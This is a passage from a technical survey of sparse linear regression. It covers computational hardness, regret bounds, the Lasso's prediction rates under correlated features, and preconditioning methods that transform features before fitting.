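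Foster, Kale and Karloff (2016) prove in *Online Sparse Linear Regression* that this freedom doesn't help. Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no learner that takes polynomial time per round can keep its regret below a polynomial in d times T^(1−δ), for any δ > 0. Its average error per round therefore can't approach that of the best sparse predictor at a rate of a polynomial in d divided by T^δ. This holds even if the learner may read any constant multiple of k log d features per round.

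Their proof again uses set covers. In each round, the reduction picks a random row of the covering table and flips a coin. On tails, it reverses the signs of both the features and the outcome. The learner therefore has to find at least one non-zero feature to learn the sign, whereas without the coin it could predict correctly by always answering 1, without reading any features.

In the earlier table of six elements and five triples, if the column for {2,3,6} is removed, any two remaining columns are both zero in at least one of the six rows. A learner that reads two features therefore reads only zeros at least a sixth of the time. When it does, the outcome is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so every prediction has an expected squared error of at least 1. With the column restored, the sum of two features predicts every outcome exactly. A learner with low regret could therefore be used to tell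 whether a cover exists.

If the learner could read every feature, any non-zero entry would reveal the sign, and the problem would be easy. The difficulty comes entirely from limited access to the features, so a clinic that can afford only a few tests per patient faces it even if it doesn't care whether its model is simple or interpretable.

With unlimited computation, a learner can achieve low regret that grows like √T over T rounds. Foster, Kale and Karloff's algorithm maintains a predictor for every set of k features and weights the sets exponentially by their estimated past errors, much like the averaging methods for ordinary sparse regression. It also reads at least two randomly chosen extra features per round to estimate how the other sets would have done.

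In October 2026, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower Bound and Upper Bounds on the Regret*, showed that √T is the right order. Suppose the learner reads k features before each prediction and r more afterwards, and let N be the number of sets of k features. Ignoring constants, their bounds are:

| | Regret |
|---|---|
| Every learner, in the worst case | at least √(dT/(k(k + r))) |
| Their algorithm for r ≥ 2 | at most (d/r) · √(T log N) |
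| Their algorithm for r = 0 or 1 | at most √(NT) · log T |

The lower bound is the first for this problem. With d = 100 and k = r = 5, it is about 1.4√T, and the upper bound is about 85√T. With r = 0, the lower bound is 2√T and the upper bound is nearly 8,700√T · log T, so the effect of reading no extra variables is still very uncertain. Both algorithms keep track of all N sets and are too slow when k is large.

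Efficient algorithms need assumptions about the data. In *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Online Sparse Linear Regression with Improved Regret Bound*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2025) assume that the outcomes follow a k-sparse linear model with Gaussian noise and that the features meet the compatibility condition, which limits how close sparse combinations of features can come to cancelling out. Their algorithm's regret is at most 4√T plus a term of order k²d² log²(dT) that also grows as the smallest non-zero coefficient of w* shrinks. That term's constant is about 10⁸, so the guarantee becomes informative only after a very large number of rounds, although earlier work under the same condition had a constant of about 5 × 10¹⁶.

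## The Lasso and its dependence on correlated features

The Lasso limits the total size of the coefficients instead of their number. In its constrained form, it minimises

‖y − Xw‖² over all w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ R,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In its penalised form, it minimises

‖y − Xw‖²/(2n) + λ‖w‖₁.

A larger λ has the same effect as a smaller R, and every solution of the penalised form also solves the constrained form for some R.

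Limiting the number of non-zero coefficients makes the search hard because the allowed vectors don't form a convex set. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have one non-zero entry each, but their midpoint (½, ½) has two. The sum of absolute values, ‖w‖₁, is 1 for all three. For any two vectors, ‖w‖₁ at the midpoint is at most the average of its values at the two ends. The Lasso's objective is therefore convex, so every local minimum is a global one and standard algorithms find it quickly.

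The absolute value also has a corner at zero. Moving a coefficient from zero to a small value t adds λ|t| to the penalty, while the fit improves by at most |t| times the feature's covariance with the residuals. The coefficient therefore stays at zero unless that covariance reaches λ. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, the Lasso moves each least squares coefficient towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is less than λ. With λ = 1, the coefficients (3.0, −0.4, 1.2, 0.9) become (2.0, 0, 0.2, 0). Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, would shrink all four but set none to zero.

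The number of non-zero coefficients in the Lasso solution depends on λ and the data, not on k. If d is at least n, there can be up to n of them, except for special designs. In *The noise barrier and the large signal bias of the Lasso*, Bellec (2018) recalls a bound that holds when λ is at least twice the largest covariance between the noise and any feature. Under this condition, the number of non-zero coefficients is at most a constant times the prediction error divided by λ², and the constant grows as the selected features become more correlated. The Lasso therefore tends to use few features when it predicts well and may use many when it doesn't. *The Lasso error is bounded iff its active set size is bounded* (2025) proves that, when d grows in proportion to n, the error stays bounded if and only if the number of selected features stays well below n. Because the Lasso can select far more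 than k features, it is an improper learner.

### The slow rate

Suppose every column of X has mean square at most 1, and set R = ‖w*‖₁. Write v for ŵ − w* and e for the noise. Since w* is within the limit, the first step of the argument for best subset selection still holds:

‖Xv‖² ≤ 2⟨e, Xv⟩.

Let M be the largest covariance between the noise and a feature, that is, the largest |⟨e, Xⱼ⟩|/n over the columns Xⱼ. The inner product is then at most nM‖v‖₁. Neither ŵ nor w* has an absolute sum above ‖w*‖₁, so ‖v‖₁ is at most 2‖w*‖₁ and

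‖Xv‖²/n ≤ 4M‖w*‖₁.

Each of the d covariances is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most σ/√n. With probability at least 95%, the largest is below σ√(2 log(40d)/n). The prediction error is therefore of order

σ‖w*‖₁ √(log d/n).

The penalised form has the same guarantee if λ is slightly above M.

This is called the slow rate because four times as many samples only halve the error. It holds for any X whose columns are suitably scaled, even if w* isn't sparse. Buhai and colleagues express it as a sample size. A number of samples proportional to ‖w*‖₁² log d is enough for a small constant error, and this can be far below d if ‖w*‖₁ is small.

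### The fast rate

If w* has only k non-zero entries and nearly sparse combinations of features don't cancel, the bound improves. Let S be the set of features that w* uses. Any weight that ŵ puts outside S has to come out of the weight on S, because ‖ŵ‖₁ can't exceed ‖w*‖₁. At least half of ‖v‖₁ therefore lies on S, so v is nearly sparse and the restricted eigenvalue constant γ applies to it:

‖v‖₁ ≤ 2√k‖v‖ ≤ 2√k · ‖Xv‖/(γ√n).

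Putting this into ‖Xv‖²/n ≤ 2M‖v‖₁ and solving for the error gives

‖Xv‖²/n ≤ 16kM²/γ²,

which is of order σ²k log d/(γ²n). For the penalised form, *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) uses a λ of at least twice M. Only a quarter of ‖v‖₁ is then certain to lie on S, which is why the definition of γ allows for vectors with a quarter of their weight on k entries.

Papers normalise γ differently. Gupte and colleagues and *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) define it through ‖Xv‖, which leads to the factor 1/γ². Buhai and colleagues define it through ‖Xv‖², so their γ is the square of the other one and their guarantee has the factor 1/γ. *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?* also uses the squared definition but states the guarantee with 1/γ², which is weaker than the derivation above allows.

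Correlations enter this proof only where it converts prediction error into coefficient error, a step that good prediction shouldn't require. For the Lasso, Bellec shows that the condition on γ reflects a real dependence on correlations, although Lu suggests that it may be an artefact of the proof. For any design, any set of k features and any λ, some w* on those features gives an expected error of at least about kλ²/φ², where φ is the compatibility constant, which is closely related to γ and never smaller. This doesn't conflict with the slow rate, which is also weak for this w* because its coefficients are large. van de Geer (2018), in *On tight bounds for the Lasso*, proves for a class of Gaussian designs that the error takes this form for every w* whose coefficients have certain signs and are large enough.

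### Two thermometers

Suppose two thermometers stand close together and the outcome, a flow of heat, depends on the difference between their readings. Scale both readings to variance 1 and let r be their correlation. The model is

y = b(x₁ − x₂) + noise.

The difference has variance 2(1 − r), so b must be 1/√(2(1 − r)) for the predictions to have mean square 1. As r approaches 1, ‖w*‖₁ = 2b grows without limit while the predictions' mean square stays at 1. We then add 998 irrelevant features, uncorrelated with the thermometers and with each other, and set n = 10,000 and σ = 1. For this design γ² = 1 − r, and λ = 0.046 exceeds all the noise covariances with probability 95%.

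van de Geer (2017), in *Some exercises with the Lasso and its compatibility constant*, gives the exact Lasso solution for such a pair when the outcomes contain no noise, which isolates the effect of the penalty. Without noise, the two guarantees lose their constants and become λ‖w*‖₁ and kλ²/γ². With λ = 0.046, they give:

| Correlation r | b | ‖w*‖₁ | Slow-rate bound | Fast-rate bound | Lasso's error |
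|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.065 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 14 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 22 | 45 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, about that of tc and ldl in the diabetes data, the error is ten times as large as for uncorrelated features. The penalty reduces the size of each coefficient by λ/(1 − r), because shrinking both together hardly changes the predictions. At a correlation of 0.99, the coefficients shrink from 7.1 to 2.5 in size. At 0.999, the Lasso sets both to zero, so its error is the same as that of always predicting zero. Both bounds then exceed 1 and are uninformative. Adding the noise back changes these errors very little.

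The Lasso misses the pair at a correlation of 0.999 because each thermometer alone has a covariance of only 0.022 with the outcome, and chance covariances between the noise and an irrelevant feature can be larger. The two thermometers are easy to detect together. Least squares on the pair lowers the total squared error by about 10,000, while with 95% probability no pair of irrelevant features lowers it by more than 32. Exhaustive search over pairs would therefore find the thermometers, and least squares on them has a prediction error of 0.0002.

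A smaller λ would keep the thermometers in the model, but it would also fit noise with the other 998 features. At a correlation of 0.999, the best compromise is a λ of about 0.003. This gives an error of about 0.08, not much better than the 0.1 of ordinary least squares, and about 780 non-zero coefficients, although k is 2.

When the Lasso selects the right features, a second step can undo the shrinkage. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.99, running least squares on the selected pair reduces the error to 0.0002. *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression* (Liu, 2026) analyses a gentler correction, which penalises movement away from the Lasso's coefficients. This correction provably lowers the prediction error when λ is large enough compared with the noise covariances of the selected features. At 0.999, the Lasso selects neither thermometer, so a second step has nothing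 to correct.

If the predictions of w* have mean square at most 1, then ‖w*‖ is at most 1/γ and ‖w*‖₁ is at most √k/γ. The thermometer example attains these bounds exactly. Substituting the bound on ‖w*‖₁ into the slow rate gives a sample size of order σ²k log d/(γ²ε²) for an error of ε, while the fast rate requires σ²k log d/(γ²ε). For a fixed ε, such as 0.1, both sample sizes therefore scale as 1/γ². Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this argument to explain why well-conditioned designs are easy even without the fast rate.

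### Other penalties have the same problem

Changing the penalty might seem to be a way out. *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?* rules this out for penalties that are a sum of separate terms, one per coefficient, where each term is symmetric around zero and never decreases as the coefficient grows in size. For any n ≥ 4, d ≥ n and k ≥ 2, and any limit R ≥ 8σ/√n on ‖w*‖₁, there is a design with normalised columns on which the worst-case expected error is at least

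c · min(σ², σR/√n),

where c is a constant. This holds even if the analyst chooses the best λ after seeing the data. It matches the Lasso's slow rate up to a factor of √(log d).

The design consists of n/2 pairs like the thermometers, each with two rows of its own, and the outcome depends on only one pair. The correlation within each pair approaches 1 at a rate of 1/√n as n grows. Every choice of λ leads to at least one of two errors. If λ is large, the penalty suppresses the pair that matters, which causes an error of order σR/√n. If λ is small, noise enters through the other pairs. Each contributes an error of order σ²/n, and there are about n/2 of them, so the total is of order σ².

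What the theorem proves depends on whether the penalty is convex:

| Method | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso and square-root Lasso | Sum of absolute values | Every solution has at least this error |
| Weighted Lasso | Absolute values with weights that may depend on X | Every solution has at least this error |
| Ridge regression | Sum of squares | Every solution has at least this error |
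| SCAD and MCP | Penalties that level off, so that large coefficients don't shrink | At least one local minimum has this error |

Weights that depend on X don't help because the worst-case w* can use the pair with the heaviest penalty. For SCAD and MCP, the global minimum may be much better, but no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find it. A second theorem covers a search that starts at a random point around zero and repeatedly moves to the best point within a small radius. On a similar design, this search ends in bad local minima often enough that its expected error is still at least of order 1/√n.

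In simulations on such a design with up to 1,000 samples, the errors of the Lasso, SCAD and MCP all fell like 1/√n, even with λ tuned to minimise the prediction error. In many runs, all three returned the zero vector. The error of best subset selection, which was given k = 2, fell like 1/n.

For designs with a given γ, using the unsquared definition, a further lower bound is the smallest of σ², kσ²/(γ²n) and σR/√n, up to a constant. The upper bound with the 1/γ² dependence derived above matches this except for logarithmic factors. The paper describes the dependence on γ as an open gap between its bounds because it uses a weaker form of the upper bound.

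The theorem doesn't cover exhaustive search, averages over sets of features, penalties that link several coefficients, or weights computed from y. It also doesn't cover methods that transform the features before fitting. On this design, replacing the two columns of each pair with their rescaled sum and difference makes all the columns uncorrelated, and the Lasso then reaches the fast rate. Buhai and colleagues therefore regard lower bounds for specific methods as only weak evidence that the problem itself is hard. More powerful convex relaxations, such as the Lasserre hierarchy, might also reach the fast rate, though the paper conjectures that no fixed level of that hierarchy does so on every design.

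### Correlations that do no harm

Strong correlation can also make prediction easier for the Lasso. Dalalyan, Hebiri and Lederer (2014), in *On the prediction performance of the Lasso*, consider designs in which every feature is a linear combination of the same s features. However large d is, noise can then enter the predictions in only s dimensions. For every λ, the expected error is at most

2λ²s/ν² + 2σ²s/n,

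where ν measures how far the s features are from cancelling among themselves. Even if ν is small, the analyst can choose a tiny λ, because there are no other directions through which noise could enter. The thermometers were a problem for the Lasso only because the 998 other features kept λ high.

The features need only lie close to the span of s of them. Let ρ be the largest distance from any feature column, scaled to length 1, to that span. Only the parts of the features outside the span require a penalty, so λ can be multiplied by ρ. Suppose 1,000 sensors all measure nearly the same five quantities, with ρ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and σ = 1. Then λ can fall from 0.046 to 0.00046. For a w* with ‖w*‖₁ = 4.5, the error bound drops from about 0.82 to 0.011. The analyst usually doesn't know ρ, but Dalalyan and colleagues suggest choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests each value on held-out data.

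Their main application is a signal that stays constant except for k jumps. Feature j is 0 before time j and 1 from then on, so the coefficients are the sizes of the jumps. Neighbouring features are almost identical, with correlations of up to about 1 − 1/n. Even so, the Lasso with the usual λ has a prediction error of order σ²k(log n)²/n, provided the distances between jumps are a fixed fraction of n. If the Lasso puts a jump one step too late, it selects the wrong feature, but its predictions hardly change.

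The result is worse when jumps are close together. In van de Geer's 2018 paper, the squared compatibility constant for this design is, up to a factor of at most 4, the harmonic mean of the distances between jumps divided by n. A signal that jumps up and returns a few steps later is the difference between two nearly identical features, like the heat flow between the thermometers. High correlation between a relevant and an irrelevant feature therefore does little damage to prediction by itself. It hurts prediction when the signal lies in the small difference between the two and λ must be large because there are many other features.

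Moderate correlations can also harm the Lasso. A design by Dalalyan and colleagues with n = 5,000 has 99 pairs of features. Every feature has the value 50 in the first row. Each pair also has its own row, where one member is 50 and the other is −50. All other entries are zero. The two members of a pair are uncorrelated, and features from different pairs have a correlation of one half. The true weight vector w* gives a weight of 1 to only the two members of the first pair, so the true predictions are 100 in the first row and 0 elsewhere. The noise in each row is +1 or −1.

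Fitting the first row takes a total weight of about 2, but it makes no difference which features carry it. The Lasso can spread the weight over all 99 pairs and pick from each the member whose sign matches the noise in that pair's row. A weight of about 0.02 on that member reproduces the row's noise at no extra penalty. The error is then about 99/5,000, or 0.02, which is as large as that of ordinary least squares and 50 times that of least squares on the first pair alone. A larger λ adds more error in the first row than it removes from the others. For general n, Dalalyan and colleagues prove that whatever λ is, the error is at least 1/(2√(2n)) with probability at least one half.

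No two features in this design are nearly identical, but γ is still 0 because spreading weight evenly over the other pairs gives exactly the same predictions as w*. The appendix to *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?* shows that a small change to the Lasso restores the fast rate on a close variant of this design. If one pair is exempt from the penalty, that pair can fit the first row by itself, and the Lasso can no longer fit the noise without increasing the penalty.

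## Transforming the features before fitting

When two thermometers have a correlation of 0.999, the Lasso misses the heat flow between them because the penalty on the true coefficients, 22 and −22, is too large. An analyst who knows about the pair can replace the two readings with their sum and their difference, each rescaled to variance 1. The heat flow then has a coefficient of 1 on the difference and 0 on the sum, so ‖w*‖₁ falls from 45 to 1. With the same λ of 0.046 and no noise in the outcomes, the Lasso's error falls from 1.0 to 0.002.

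Preconditioning applies this idea to a whole design. The analyst chooses an invertible matrix S with d rows and d columns, each column describing a new feature as a combination of the old ones, and then:

1. replaces X by XS,
2. runs the Lasso on XS and y, which gives a coefficient vector û,
3. returns ŵ = Sû.

In the new coordinates, w* becomes u* = S⁻¹w*, which makes the same predictions. Only the penalty changes, from ‖w‖₁ to ‖S⁻¹w‖₁. A good S makes the new features nearly uncorrelated while keeping u* sparse, or at least small in norm.

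These two aims can conflict. Suppose the outcome equals the first thermometer's reading. The original w* has one non-zero coefficient, but u* has two, 0.9997 on the sum and 0.022 on the difference. The Lasso drops the smaller coefficient and shrinks the other, and mapping the result back gives a weight of 0.48 on each thermometer. The predictions are still good, but the output uses two features although k is 1, so the preconditioned Lasso is an improper learner. If a new feature combines all d old ones, a single coefficient in û can put weight on every original feature.

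Allowing a dense output can make the computation much easier. Kelner, Koehler and colleagues (2022) note in *Distributional Hardness Against Preconditioned Lasso via Erasure-Robust Designs* that if some features are exactly dependent, finding a k-sparse predictor with no error is NP-hard even with unlimited samples. Allowing non-linear outputs doesn't help further when the covariances of the features are known. A learner can generate artificial rows, label them with its non-linear predictor, and run ordinary least squares on them. Because the true relationship is linear, the resulting linear predictor is at least as accurate as the non-linear one, given enough artificial rows.

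Statisticians also use "preconditioning" to mean multiplying X and y by a matrix on the left, which mixes observations instead of features. *Decorrelation Before Variable Selection* (2026) compares left and right transforms applied before choosing features. The results below concern prediction with right transforms.

### Features that form a chain or a tree

Suppose the features are a stock's price on d successive days, and each price is the previous one plus an independent random step. Prices on neighbouring days are then almost identical. *On the Power of Preconditioning in Sparse Linear Regression* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) proves that the Lasso needs at least order √d samples to recover some w* with only two non-zero coefficients, even when there is no noise and every feature is scaled to variance 1.

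Subtracting each price from the next recovers the independent steps, which removes all correlation. But the price on day 3 is the sum of the first three steps, so with d = 4 the sparse coefficient vector (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). With many days, a model that uses one price can need thousands of steps after the transformation.

A second transformation restores sparsity. The Haar wavelet transform replaces the steps with their total, the difference between the totals of the first and second halves, the same difference within each half, and so on, all suitably scaled. The coefficient vector (1, 1, 1, 0) becomes (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0.71), which is no sparser, but the benefit grows with d. If w* is k-sparse, the coefficients of the steps change value in at most k places, and each change affects only one wavelet at each scale. At most k log₂ d + 1 coefficients are therefore non-zero in the new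 coordinates, which is 31 for 32,768 days and k = 2. The transform is a rotation, so the new features remain uncorrelated.

In a noiseless simulation with that many days, Kelner and colleagues set the outcome to three times the last day's price change. The preconditioned method needed far fewer samples than the ordinary one to recover w* exactly.

The same approach works for more general dependency graphs, in which each feature is a node and an edge joins two features if they remain correlated after adjusting for all the others. The prices form a chain because, once today's price is known, earlier prices don't help predict tomorrow's. A graph has small treewidth t if removing about t nodes splits it into much smaller pieces with no edges between them, and the same is true of each piece. A chain or tree has treewidth 1. A time series in which each value depends directly on the last k values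 has treewidth at most k.

The algorithm finds such a separating group, removes its influence from the rest, and repeats this within each piece. It requires the graph as input but not the covariances, and it runs in polynomial time. With at least order kt log³ d samples, its error is of order σ²kt√(log t) · log² d/n, however strongly the features are correlated.

Kelner and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every graph of treewidth t, there are Gaussian features with that graph on which every preconditioned Lasso needs at least order t^(1/20) samples to recover some w* with order log d non-zero coefficients. This bound grows very slowly, since t^(1/20) is only about 2 even at t = 1,000,000. For some graphs, however, the same approach gives a lower bound proportional to d when k is a power of log d.

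### Designs that no change of basis repairs

The construction behind the linear lower bound starts from a random matrix M with d columns, fewer than d rows, and only a few ones in each row. The inverse of the features' covariance matrix is MᵀM plus η times the identity, where η is tiny. The combination of features given by each row of M then has variance at most 1, although the features themselves typically have variances of order 1/η. The design therefore has many near-cancellations like that of the thermometers, but they overlap.

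The directions with very large variance are those that M maps to zero, and none of them is close to a sparse vector. The Lasso fails whether or not S rescales these directions. If S rescales them to even out the variances, sparse vectors become dense, and if it does not, the new features are still badly conditioned.

The 2021 theorem shows that for each S there is some w* on which the method fails, but w* may depend on S. If w* is drawn from a fixed distribution, the proof guarantees failure only with probability of order 1/d. An analyst might therefore succeed by trying a few transformations.

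The 2022 paper rules this out. It gives a covariance matrix and a single distribution over w*, with hard vectors taken from the rows of M. On this example, every invertible S fails with probability close to 1 unless n is of order d. S may depend on the covariances but not on the samples. If polynomially many transformations are fixed in advance, they all fail together, so choosing S at random doesn't help either. For non-invertible transformations that add coordinates, Kelner and colleagues prove a failure probability of about one half, provided the number of coordinates is limited.

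The proof is difficult because S can now fail on a few near-cancellations and still succeed for most draws of w*. Ruling out such an S requires a matrix M whose remaining rows still determine nearly all entries of a sparse vector after an adversary deletes a few rows. Kelner and colleagues prove that sparse random matrices have this property.

These theorems concern a family of methods and do not imply that the problem itself is hard. Kelner and colleagues do not conjecture that it is, and they consider it plausible that an algorithm designed for their distribution would succeed.

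### A few near-dependencies among many features

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of d features are the variances along d uncorrelated directions. A near-dependency among the features produces an eigenvalue close to zero. With the two thermometers and 998 unrelated features, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.001 and all the others lie between 1 and 2, so a single direction causes the Lasso to fail.

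In *Feature Adaptation for Sparse Linear Regression*, Kelner, Koehler and colleagues (2023) allow the features' covariance matrix to have up to q unusually small and q unusually large eigenvalues. Let ρ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest of the remaining eigenvalues. They assume that the learner knows the covariance matrix, for instance from a large data set without outcomes. Their algorithm looks for the features responsible for the near-dependencies, then runs the Lasso without penalising the coefficients of those features.

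Large eigenvalues do the Lasso little harm. Small ones are harder to handle, because looking at the directions of low variance doesn't reveal every feature involved. Consider the dependency

1000(x₁ − x₂) − x₃ − x₄ = 0.

Nearly all the weight in this direction is on x₁ and x₂, so a first pass finds only those two. Subtracting their part then leaves x₃ + x₄, and a second pass finds the other two. After k passes, the algorithm has found a set that accounts for every near-dependency among at most k features. Older methods that cluster correlated features work well for pairs but can miss dependencies among three or more.

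The theorem guarantees that this set has at most (7k)^(2k+1) · q members. For k = 2 and a single small eigenvalue, that bound is already 537,824, so the theorem is informative only when d is very large. Even so, Kelner and colleagues' method clearly outperformed the ordinary Lasso in a noiseless simulation with 1,000 features, ten three-way near-dependencies and 13 relevant features. A second version of the algorithm adds new features for each set of k suspicious ones. It needs fewer samples but takes more time.

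The same paper gives the first algorithm that, with close to the minimum number of samples, beats exhaustive search by a power of d for every Gaussian design and any fixed k above 1. It runs in time about d^(k−c/k) for some constant c, instead of dᵏ, and its error falls like 1/√n. This is compatible with the evidence that k-sparse regression takes time dᵏ, because that evidence concerns nearly exact optimisation over k-sparse vectors on worst-case designs.

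### Features driven by hidden variables

Knowing the full covariance matrix is a strong assumption when d is larger than n. *Lasso with Latents* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and uses a simpler transformation that only rescales each feature.

In the main model, a few hidden variables cause the correlations between features. Each feature is a combination of h hidden variables plus a part of its own that is independent of everything else. For example, two thermometers measure the same room's temperature with small independent errors. If their readings are scaled to have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.999, each error has a variance of 0.001.

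Analysts usually scale features to variance 1 before running the Lasso. Kelner and colleagues observe that scaling each feature by the standard deviation of its own part, here √0.001 = 0.032, would be better. This is equivalent to multiplying the penalty on each thermometer's coefficient by 0.032, which makes the penalty on w* proportional to 1.4 instead of 45. The 1.4 is the same at any other correlation, because the coefficients grow as fast as the errors shrink. Without noise in the outcomes, the Lasso's error with λ = 0.046 is 0.004, the same as for uncorrelated thermometers.

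The learner doesn't know the variances of these independent parts, and the data may not determine them. The algorithm therefore starts with the usual scaling and adjusts it as follows:

1. For each feature, it looks for a combination with the other features that nearly cancels. The scaled coefficient of the feature must be 1, and the sum of the absolute values of all scaled coefficients may be at most 16k.
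2. If the combination with the smallest mean square has a mean square of at most 1, the algorithm halves the assumed variance of that feature's own part and repeats the search.
3. Otherwise, it stops and runs the Lasso with the resulting scaling.

With exact covariances, the procedure halves the value for each thermometer nine times, from 1 to 1/512, or about 0.002, which is within a factor of two of the correct value. It needs to halve the value for each unrelated feature only once.

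If the learner knew the correct scaling, order (k + h) log d samples would be enough. The algorithm needs order (k² + h) log d samples because its guarantee for the estimated scaling is weaker. In the worst case, the sample size is quadratic in k. Kelner and colleagues give evidence, based on sparse PCA with a negative spike, that efficient algorithms can't avoid this quadratic dependence.

The same procedure works for covariances with a few outlying eigenvalues, where it replaces the exponential dependence on k with a polynomial one. The following table gives the number of samples each method needs for an error that is a small fraction of σ². It omits constants and, in the second and third rows, a further logarithmic factor.

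| Assumption | What the learner must know | Samples | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency graph of treewidth t (2021) | The graph | kt log³ d | Polynomial |
| Up to q outlying eigenvalues at each end (2023) | All covariances | kρ log d + k^(O(k)) · q | About d³ |
| The same, second version (2023) | All covariances | kρ log d + k² log k + q | Polynomial in n, d, qᵏ and k^(k²) |
| h hidden variables (2024) | No covariances | (k² + h) log d | Polynomial |
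| Up to q outlying eigenvalues at each end (2024) | No covariances | (k⁴ρ + k²q) log d | Polynomial |

The polynomial running times in the last two rows also include the logarithm of a ratio of variances, which matters only when the features are almost exactly dependent.

### Choosing the relevant features at random

All these methods make assumptions about the design and allow any sparse w*. In November 2025, Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead allowed any design whose columns have mean square at most 1 and assumed that the k relevant features are a uniformly random set. The coefficients on those features can be anything, as long as the predictions of w* have mean square at most 1.

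Their algorithm reaches a prediction error of ε with a number of samples of order

σ²k⁴(log log κ)² log d/(ε²δ).

Here δ is the fraction of possible feature sets on which the algorithm may fail. On all other sets it succeeds with probability at least 0.9 over the noise and its own random choices, and repeating it raises this probability. In this paper, κ is the length ‖w‖ of the longest k-sparse vector w whose predictions have mean square 1, rather than a ratio. For the thermometers at a correlation of 0.999, κ is about 32. The running time is polynomial in n, d, 1/δ and log κ.

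The theorem might seem to follow from the Lasso's slow rate. If near-dependencies are rare, a random set of features usually avoids them, so w* is usually short. For instance, with one pair of thermometers among 1,000 features and k = 10, a random set contains both thermometers with probability 0.00009.

This argument fails when near-dependencies are everywhere. For example, suppose a square table with 1,000 rows has 1 + η on the diagonal, with η = 0.01, and 1 everywhere else. Any two columns are nearly identical. The difference between columns 5 and 9 is 0.01 in row 5, −0.01 in row 9, and zero elsewhere, so scaling it to a mean square of 1 requires coefficients of about 2,236 and −2,236 on the two columns. The same is true of every other pair. Any random set with at least two features therefore allows a w* with ‖w*‖₁ of about 4,500, which is too large for the slow rate to be useful.

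A change of basis fixes this design. Keep feature 1 and replace every other feature xⱼ by

zⱼ = 2,236 · (xⱼ − x₁).

The long vector above becomes z₅ − z₉, with coefficients of 1 and −1. Other predictors may need a large coefficient on x₁, but the algorithm can leave that one coordinate unpenalised.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define a good preconditioner as a change of basis together with a small set I of coordinates whose coefficients may be large. It has to meet three conditions:

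- Every new feature has mean square at most 1.
- Each original feature is a combination of its own replacement and the features in I.
- For all but a fraction δ of the possible feature sets, every w* on that set with predictions of mean square at most 1 has coefficients outside I of at most constant size.

The second condition ensures that w* has at most k non-zero coefficients outside I in the new coordinates, and the third then bounds the sum of their absolute values by order k. Without the first condition, we could satisfy the third trivially by multiplying the features by a huge number, which makes all coefficients small.

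### Building the transformation for any design

The algorithm starts with the original features and an empty I. Initially, the coefficients can be as large as κ. One pass reduces this limit to √κ by repeating the following steps:

1. Draw a random set T of k − 1 features.
2. For every other feature j, consider all combinations of j and the features in T that have mean square at most 1, and find the one with the largest coefficient on j. This is a convex problem, so standard methods solve it quickly.
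3. If the coefficient exceeds √κ for at least δd/(3k) features, add T to I and replace each of those features with the combination found for it. Otherwise, draw a new T.

A coefficient above √κ means feature j is almost a combination of the features in T, with a remainder of size below 1/√κ. Replacing the feature with a scaled-up copy of this remainder divides its coefficient in any predictor by more than √κ, so a coefficient of at most κ becomes at most √κ.

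An averaging argument shows that suitable sets T are easy to find when the third condition fails. Suppose more than a fraction δ of the possible feature sets allow a coefficient above √κ. If we draw a random set of k features and then a random member of it, that member has such a coefficient with probability at least δ/k. Drawing the other k − 1 features first and this member last gives the same distribution. So for at least a fraction δ/(2k) of the sets T, at least a fraction δ/(2k) of the remaining features have such a coefficient when added to T. A modest number of random draws will almost certainly produce such a T.

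Each successful round handles at least δd/(3k) new features, so a pass has at most 3k/δ rounds and adds fewer than 3k²/δ features to I. Each further pass replaces the limit with its square root. Starting from κ = 10¹², the limits are 10⁶, 1,000, 32, 5.6 and 2.4, so five passes are enough. The number of passes grows like log log κ, so even extreme correlations require only a few passes. Since each pass may fail on some feature sets, the algorithm divides δ among the passes, and the final size of I is of order k²(log log κ)²/δ.

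The last step is least squares with a limit of order k on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients outside I. The algorithm also limits the mean square of the predictions to 1. The analysis combines two familiar arguments. The coordinates in I absorb noise like a known set of features, and the others obey the slow rate. If |I| is the number of coordinates in I, the error is of order

σk(√|I| + √(log d))/√n.

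Mapping the result back to the original features gives a vector that may be dense.

Substituting the size of I gives a slightly smaller sample size than the formula above, because log d is added to k²/δ instead of multiplying it. With k = 10, σ = 1, κ = 1,000, and ε and δ both 0.1, the bound is still about 40 million samples, ignoring constants. Ordinary least squares needs only 10 million when d = 1,000,000, so the new guarantee doesn't help there. With 100 million features, ordinary least squares needs a billion samples, while the bound hardly changes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether the factor 1/ε², which comes from the slow rate, can be improved to 1/ε.

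For Gaussian random designs, the same number of samples gives a small error on new observations, even when the covariances are unknown.

The set I can't be much smaller in general. Suppose the features form about k²/δ groups, each made up of near-copies of one signal. As in the birthday problem, k random features include two from the same group with probability of order δ. The difference between those two features may then matter, so a good preconditioner needs I to contain a feature from a large share of the groups.

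### What a hard instance must look like

If an efficient algorithm fails to predict well with this many samples, the relevant features must belong to the small fraction δ of sets that the theorem excludes. Constructing a hard instance therefore requires choosing the relevant features with the design in mind. An unusual design is not enough if the relevant features are chosen at random, even when their coefficients are unfavourable.

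The constructions described so far do this. The heat flow depends on exactly the two features that nearly cancel. In the 2022 lower bound, w* is random but comes from the rows of the matrix that defines the covariances. There are fewer than d such rows, compared with roughly dᵏ/k! possible sets of k features, so hardness on this distribution does not contradict the random-support theorem.

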